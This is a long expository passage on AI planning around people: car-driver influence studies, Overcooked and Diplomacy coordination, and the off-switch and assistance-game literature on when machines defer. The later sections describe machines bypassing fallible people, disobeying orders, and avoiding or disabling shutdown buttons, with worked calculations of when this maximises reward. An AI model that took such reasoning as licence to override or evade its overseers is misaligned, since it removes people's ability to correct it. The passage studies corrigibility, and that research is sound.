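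The planner produced human-like manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, blocked two lanes to move her into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that she would go first.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the user study, in which ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator with a view from above. In some runs, the autonomous car's reward covered only its own safety and speed, while in others it also included an effect on the driver, such as slowing her down. Drivers slowed down, changed lanes and went first at the junction much more often or more strongly when the car planned for them to do so, and every difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Their reactions were still weaker than those of the ideal driver in the car's model.

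The study is good evidence that a car can use an imperfect model of drivers to influence them, but weaker evidence that relying on this influence is safe, because a crash in a simulator hurts nobody and each driver faced only one car. Sadigh also warns that some aggressive drivers would not brake for a car merging in front of them. Suppose merging has a payoff of 1 for the car if the other driver brakes and −1,000 if she doesn't. Merging is then worthwhile only if she brakes more than 99.9% of the time, so a model that predicts 95% of drivers correctly is not nearly accurate enough.

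One way to reduce the risk is to test the driver first. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, had the car edge forward or nudge towards the next lane to find out whether the other driver was paying attention. Sadigh writes the car's reward as

λ × (entropy before − entropy after) + ordinary reward

The entropy measures uncertainty about what kind of driver she is, and λ sets how much the car will give up to reduce it. Suppose she is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If attentive drivers brake for a nudge 90% of the time and distracted drivers 10% of the time, a nudge gives the car an average of 0.53 bits of the 1 bit it needs to tell which kind she is. The car learns nothing by driving straight on if neither kind of driver reacts. The researchers found that probing identified drivers much better than passive observation did.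 The nudge must be safe even when a distracted driver misses it, so the ordinary reward still penalises collisions.

Real traffic may be harder to model than these experiments suggest. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) rebuilt the driver model of Sadigh and colleagues with minor changes and compared it with recordings of highway traffic. The model predicted the right kind of manoeuvre, such as a lane change or following another car, only 40% of the time. The study did not measure how such errors would affect a particular car. The result counts against this driver model, but it doesn't show that planning around people's reactions is a mistake.

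The best field evidence for relying on people to cooperate comes from Trautman, who ran a robot through a busy university dining hall 488 times. A planner that predicted people and the robot would make room for each other did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely, even with nearly one person per square metre. A planner that ignored this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Relying on people was safer here, though bumping into a diner does much less harm than a crash on a road.

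Cars that react to people may also be easier for people to deal with. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested drivers in virtual reality at junctions where it was unclear who should go first. The drivers reported better experiences with a car that responded to their behaviour in familiar ways than with cars that always or never gave way. This comparison covered only how drivers felt, so it provides little evidence on whether the responsive car was safer or faster.

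### Cooking with a stranger

Shared tasks provide a stricter test, because a robot that only keeps out of the way achieves nothing. Much of the research uses *Overcooked*, the cooking game described earlier. One of its kitchens is a ring that two players can walk around clockwise or anticlockwise, and they block each other if they choose opposite directions. This is the corridor problem again, but the players must solve it repeatedly as they cook.

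AI developers often train game-playing programs by self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this suits competition better than cooperation. In the paper's competitive example, a program that expects perfect play from its opponent expects to score 3, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative example, a program that expects perfect play from its partner aims for a score of 8, and gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

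The researchers trained some AI partners by self-play, some in small populations of AI players, and some with a program that imitated people. The imitation program learned from about half of the roughly 16 games recorded between pairs of people in each kitchen. Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of AI partner. The partners trained with the imitation program scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01).

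In the ring, partners trained by self-play usually acted as if everyone would walk in one particular direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The partners trained with the imitation program could lead or follow. People also adapted, learning where the self-play partners would go and staying out of their path, which probably made those partners look better than they were.

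The result depends partly on the researchers' decision to exclude 41 games in which people mostly watched the AI player or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). A robot in a public corridor will also meet people who behave this way.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) showed that an AI partner can do well without a model of people. They trained 32 programs by self-play, each from a different random start, so they settled on different habits. They saved three versions of each program (untrained, half-trained and fully trained) and trained a new partner to play well with all 96.

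The new partner played with 114 people and outscored partners trained by self-play, in a population, or with an imitation of people (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it, though only narrowly over the partner trained with the imitation program (p = 0.047). In tests with another program that imitated people, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 when the new partner had trained without the untrained and half-trained versions. More variety in training helped up to a point. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 starting programs to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

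These results make it much more plausible that imitating people helped in the earlier experiment only by exposing the AI partner to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation unlikely, partly because population training had not helped. But their populations had only three members, which Strouse and colleagues suspect was too few to keep much variety. The new results don't settle the question, because the imitation program used by Strouse and colleagues learned from only half of five recordings per kitchen, and a better one might have closed the gap.

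Later work improved the variety in training. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four AI partners with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Only the partner trained on deliberately different conventions beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

However, all of Strouse and colleagues' training partners aimed to deliver as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. The partner trained by the earlier method added onions to this player's pots, producing worthless mixed soups. Training with clumsy partners prepares a machine for people's mistakes but not for people with different aims. The 2023 paper recommends adding partners with unusual preferences, which requires guessing what those preferences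 might be.

### Staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time, and each has to cooperate with some rivals against others. The studies here used a version in which players can't talk. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a program called DORA that learned without any human data. DORA was better than people at a two-player version but did poorly in the full game when the other players weren't copies of itself.

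Programs that imitate people fit in better but also copy people's weak moves. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) combines imitation with search, in which a program looks ahead for better moves. The program maximises the value of its moves minus a penalty for departing from human play:

value − λ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the imitation of people)

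For a single choice with known values, the best policy is then

P(move) ∝ (probability that people choose it) × exp(value / λ)

This is the Boltzmann rule with 1/λ in place of β, and it starts from human habits instead of equal chances. Suppose people in the commuter's building pass on the right 80% of the time, and a search values passing on the left 0.1 higher. With λ at 0.01, the robot almost always passes on the left, which surprises people. With λ at 0.1 it passes on the left 40% of the time, and with a very large λ it does so 20% of the time.

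In Diplomacy, search with a light penalty (λ = 0.001) scored about 5% higher than ordinary search and predicted human moves about 6% better. With a heavier penalty (λ = 0.1), it predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and played much better. These results show that a planner can sometimes become stronger and more human-like at once, because a good move in Diplomacy depends on what the other players expect. The researchers measured predictions on 226 human games but strength against the imitation program, so the scores don't show how well the planner would play against people.

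### When a better prediction gives a worse plan

The *Overcooked* experiments offer some evidence that better predictions help. Carroll and colleagues used each program to predict what people would do. The self-play programs predicted badly, as one would expect of programs that treat a partner as a copy of themselves. The imitation program predicted much better, and the AI partners trained with it did better with people, though they did less well in the two kitchens where the imitation was poorest.

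A fairly good model of a person can still produce a terrible plan. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that searched ahead for the best way to cooperate with a simulated person. It did well with an exact model of that person, but with an imitation trained on different recordings, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner, and the two earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. Nothing broke the loop because both players always took their most likely action, as randomness would have made the planning too slow.

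A model can have a good average score even if its errors lead to unsafe decisions. Suppose the commuter keeps north on 98% of mornings and crosses south on 2%, and two models each give the same forecast every morning. The first gives north a probability of 99.9% and has an average log loss of 0.20 bits. The second gives it 90% and has a loss of 0.22 bits. The first model has the better score, but a robot that uses it will pass on the south side, where the real risk is 2%, twice the limit. A robot that uses the second model will wait, as the safety rule requires, even though that model overestimates the chance that the commuter crosses south.

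The average distance between predicted and real paths can be a misleading measure of a model. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a predicted path can be only slightly too far to one side and still run into a car in the next lane. A designer who looked only at this average would think the model was good, although it had predicted a crash that didn't happen. They recommend checking whether a model predicts the right manoeuvre before measuring details such as the gap between cars. They also accept that a poor predictor may be good enough if the car can drive safely despite its errors. To test this, a designer can give the car's controller predictions as wrong as the model's worst ones and see whether the car still avoids a collision.

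## When should a machine defer to a person who makes mistakes?

Unlike the delivery robot in the corridor, which already has a goal, an assistant has to find out what a person wants. It can learn a lot by letting that person correct it. But people make mistakes when they give orders, so an assistant that accepts every correction will sometimes serve them badly.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a model of this relationship that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine both act in a Markov decision process and receive the same reward:

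R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ)

Here θ describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. Her actions depend on θ, so they are evidence about how the machine can earn its reward. The shared reward also avoids a problem with copying people's goals. A machine that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself, but in an assistance game it earns reward when the person gets coffee.

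Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no machine were there. In an assistance game, she may do better by acting in a way that teaches the machine what she wants. In one example, a person makes two items of office supplies, then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.48 to her and a staple 0.52. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples. The machine would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84. If she instead makes one of each, the machine infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own two items are worth 0.04 less this way, but the total is about 3.2 higher.

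### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a machine that a person can switch off. The machine can act at once without consulting her. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Its third option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to book the commuter a parking space. The booking is worth +2 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields

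0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8

If she never errs, she allows the good booking and stops the bad one, so asking yields

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2

If she judges wrongly at rate e, she sometimes blocks a good booking and sometimes allows a bad one, and asking yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 2 + 0.4 × e × (−1) = 1.2 − 1.6e

Asking the person yields an expected reward above 0.8 only if she errs less than 25% of the time. If she errs 30% of the time, asking yields 0.72, and a machine that maximises her expected reward will bypass her.

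Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a person who never errs can't lower the expected reward, and raises it whenever the action could be either good or bad. Even a highly confident machine can gain a little by asking. The machine's confidence matters much more when the person is fallible. If the machine's probability p that the booking is good is at least one third, asking raises the expected reward only while the person's error rate e is below (1 − p) / (1 + p).

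| Machine's confidence that the booking is good | Highest error rate at which asking still pays |
|---|---|
| 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

How much a machine should defer to a person depends on how uncertain it is about its task and on its estimate of the person's reliability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where deference should be low: a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

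Real people probably err less when more is at stake, as the Boltzmann rule assumes. With β at 1, the commuter would allow a good booking 88% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time, so she would be wrong 18% of the time overall. Asking her would yield 0.95, compared with 0.91 if her error rate were 18% regardless of the stakes. Asking her no longer helps when β falls below about 0.64.

For a machine whose beliefs about an action's value U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

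gain from asking = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × P(correction)

where π is the probability that she allows the action, and a correction is any decision that overrides the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision responds to the action's value. The second is what the machine would lose if she made the same number of corrections at random.

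A machine that is made more uncertain than its evidence warrants, for the sake of safety, ignores useful information about what the person wants, so it proposes worse actions. In the researchers' simulations, this effect was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### Costly questions and private information

The game also assumes that the machine asks only once and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to these assumptions, or to the assumption that the person is rational, can remove the machine's reason to defer. In the parking example, if answering took up time worth 0.5 to the commuter, asking would yield at most 0.7, and the machine would do better to book the space without asking her.

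A machine may also have reason to bypass someone who never makes a mistake, if it knows something she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine a person who wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the machine knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

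| | Program for version 1 | Program for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best rule is to refuse on version 1 and agree on version 2, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs the version 1 program without asking and asks only about the version 2 program. The average is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of rules does as well.

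If the machine could tell her which program it had, she could make every decision herself and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that full communication of this kind always makes it possible to leave the decision to the person. But they also found cases in which limited communication, or giving the person more information, led the machine to defer less. An engineer therefore can't assume that adding a short status message will make the machine defer more often.

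### Obeying an order or inferring its purpose

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a person who gives a robot a series of orders. An obedient robot carries out each one. Another robot uses the orders to infer what she wants, then does whatever seems best for her, even if she ordered something else. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two behave identically only if she never errs. The less rational she is, the greater the inferring robot's eventual advantage, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

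Suppose the main road is worth 2 to the commuter and the side road 1, and she orders her driverless car to take the main road on 73% of mornings. An obedient car gets her 1.73 on average, while a car that has worked out her preference takes the main road every time and gets her 2.

The gain can become a loss if the car lacks information about something that matters to her. Suppose that on 30% of mornings she takes her child to a school on the side road, which makes the side road worth 3 and the main road 0. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the three kinds of car perform as follows.

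| Car | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Infers her preferences and knows about the school | 2.30 |
| Obeys every order | 2.07 |
| Infers her preferences but doesn't know about the school | 1.40 |

The last car treats her orders to drive to the school as mistakes. She tells it to take the main road on 53% of mornings, so it infers that she slightly prefers that road and takes it every day.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 possible actions. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made robots obey more than they needed to, but they still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many instead of too few.

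A wrong β did no harm to a robot that chose the single reward function that best explained the person's orders, because changing β doesn't change how the robot ranks actions. But it could mislead a robot that combined the orders with prior beliefs, because β determines how much weight the orders get against those beliefs.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only that one order, would have chosen the same action. For a best-fit robot, the two should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, the test protected robots with missing features and barely worsened the performance of the others. But it works only if the first ten orders reveal the missing feature, which they wouldn't if the school holidays had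 just begun.

### Machines that are wrong about people

A machine that decides when to defer may overestimate how often the person errs. If the commuter's true error rate is 10%, asking her about the parking space is worth 1.04. A machine that estimates it at 30% will value asking at 0.72 and act without her, leaving her 0.24 worse off on average. It also misses the chance to learn that it was wrong about her.

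The machine could also become certain of the wrong reward function. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a programming error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one machine in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54 and always takes it. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Even if she gained 2 in every other case, that would add only 1.9 to the average, so she would be better off without the machine.

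Giving her a shutdown button doesn't help. The faulty machine treats her order as evidence about θ, but its reward function ranks carrying on above shutting down for every value of θ. The proofs that a machine does better by deferring don't apply here because they assume that the machine's beliefs about θ and the reward function are correct. *Human Control* (2023) lists strict conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will obey a shutdown order, including that the person never orders a shutdown when none is needed.

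Learning can make the problem worse. As a machine watches someone, it becomes less uncertain about what she wants and has less reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the machine has learned the right reward function, but a machine with a misspecified model can make confident mistakes, like the observer who became 99.6% sure about the distant bakery. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty as the only safeguard, because an off switch matters most when the machine is confidently wrong.

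### Deference without an estimate

Carey considers programming the machine to shut down whenever the person orders it to, whatever it has inferred. The person can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 if the machine works and 0 if it is faulty, which averages 0.9.

This works only if the machine can't avoid the button. A faulty machine that predicts it will have to obey a shutdown order may take a route on which nobody can give one. Rewarding the machine for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even a working machine will switch itself off. If the reward equals what the machine expects to get by continuing after it reaches the button, it will still avoid the button whenever that gains it slightly more.

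In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives the machine five separate objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer, and proves that the machine then defers in the off-switch game even when it and the person have different information.

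The machine then defers whether or not it thinks the person is reliable, so it also obeys her mistakes. If the commuter errs 40% of the time, always asking about parking yields 0.56 instead of 0.8. Ignoring a commuter who errs 10% of the time loses the same 0.24. But a person who keeps the switch can still correct the machine later, which is a good reason to prefer too much deference to too little when nobody can check the machine's estimates. Even with the proof, engineers still have to build a machine that really has these objectives.

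Asking a person more than once can make the answer more reliable. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a machine that allows for human error by asking for confirmation several times, then obeys because it has committed itself to do so. Suppose the commuter errs 30% of the time, independently each time. The majority of three answers is wrong 22% of the time, so asking yields 0.85, which is better than acting alone. If she makes the same mistake every time, as someone with a systematic bias would, repeating the question doesn't help.

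Another approach changes how the machine interprets what people do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who each have one more block to place. One design needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives this design a probability of 20%. She places her block at the side. Someone who wanted the other design would also do that half the time, so the robot's probability rises only to 33%, and it puts its block on top, building the wrong design. If she had started on top, the robot would have placed its block at the side, so neither of her moves leads to the design she wants.

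The robot can avoid this by assuming that she places her block to send a message. Someone who wanted the other design would put her block on top to make that clear, so a block at the side must mean that both blocks belong there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. But their result assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and they didn't test it on people. Someone who wanted the other design but chose between the two placements at random would get the wrong structure half the time.

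The programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) completes only text that a language model predicts with high confidence, such as routine code, and leaves the less predictable design decisions to the person. It does this without inferring the person's goals. An assistant like this has little opportunity to overrule anyone, but it also can't help with the harder choices.

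### Building a house with an assistant

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very small worlds, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game *Minecraft*, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Both gain 1 point for each correct change and lose 1 for each wrong one.

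A standard reinforcement learning method mostly learned to do nothing, because early in training its guesses were usually wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action. During training, it uses these predictions to search ahead for helpful moves.

This requires a model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were trained to earn as much reward as possible, one of them with added randomness that approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three were trained to imitate recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with search, like the *Diplomacy* programs described earlier. The table compares four of the models with real people building alone.

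| Human model | Log loss in predicting people's actions | Share of house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models built much faster than people and predicted human actions badly, and assistants trained with these models did worst. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with search, which predicted almost as well and built at nearly a human pace.

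Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The assistant also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

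This is good evidence that assistance games can work with real people and a realistic human model, but the task left out much of what makes deference difficult. Participants worked from a blueprint that specified their goal exactly and didn't change. Every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks, so the assistant couldn't be missing a kind of goal, as the car was with the school. A mistake carried a one-point penalty and was easy to undo. Nobody tested whether the assistant would let people switch it off.

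Later work covers more varied tasks. In *MindZero* (2026), 12 people completed household tasks 19.7% faster with an assistant trained to infer what they were doing, compared with 2.6% for the same language model before that training. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in assistance games, with messages as the actions and a written description of the user's task as the hidden goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a conversational version in which the assistant decides whether a clarifying question is worth asking. Its benchmarks are more realistic because they deliberately give the assistant an imperfect model of the user, but the users are simulated.
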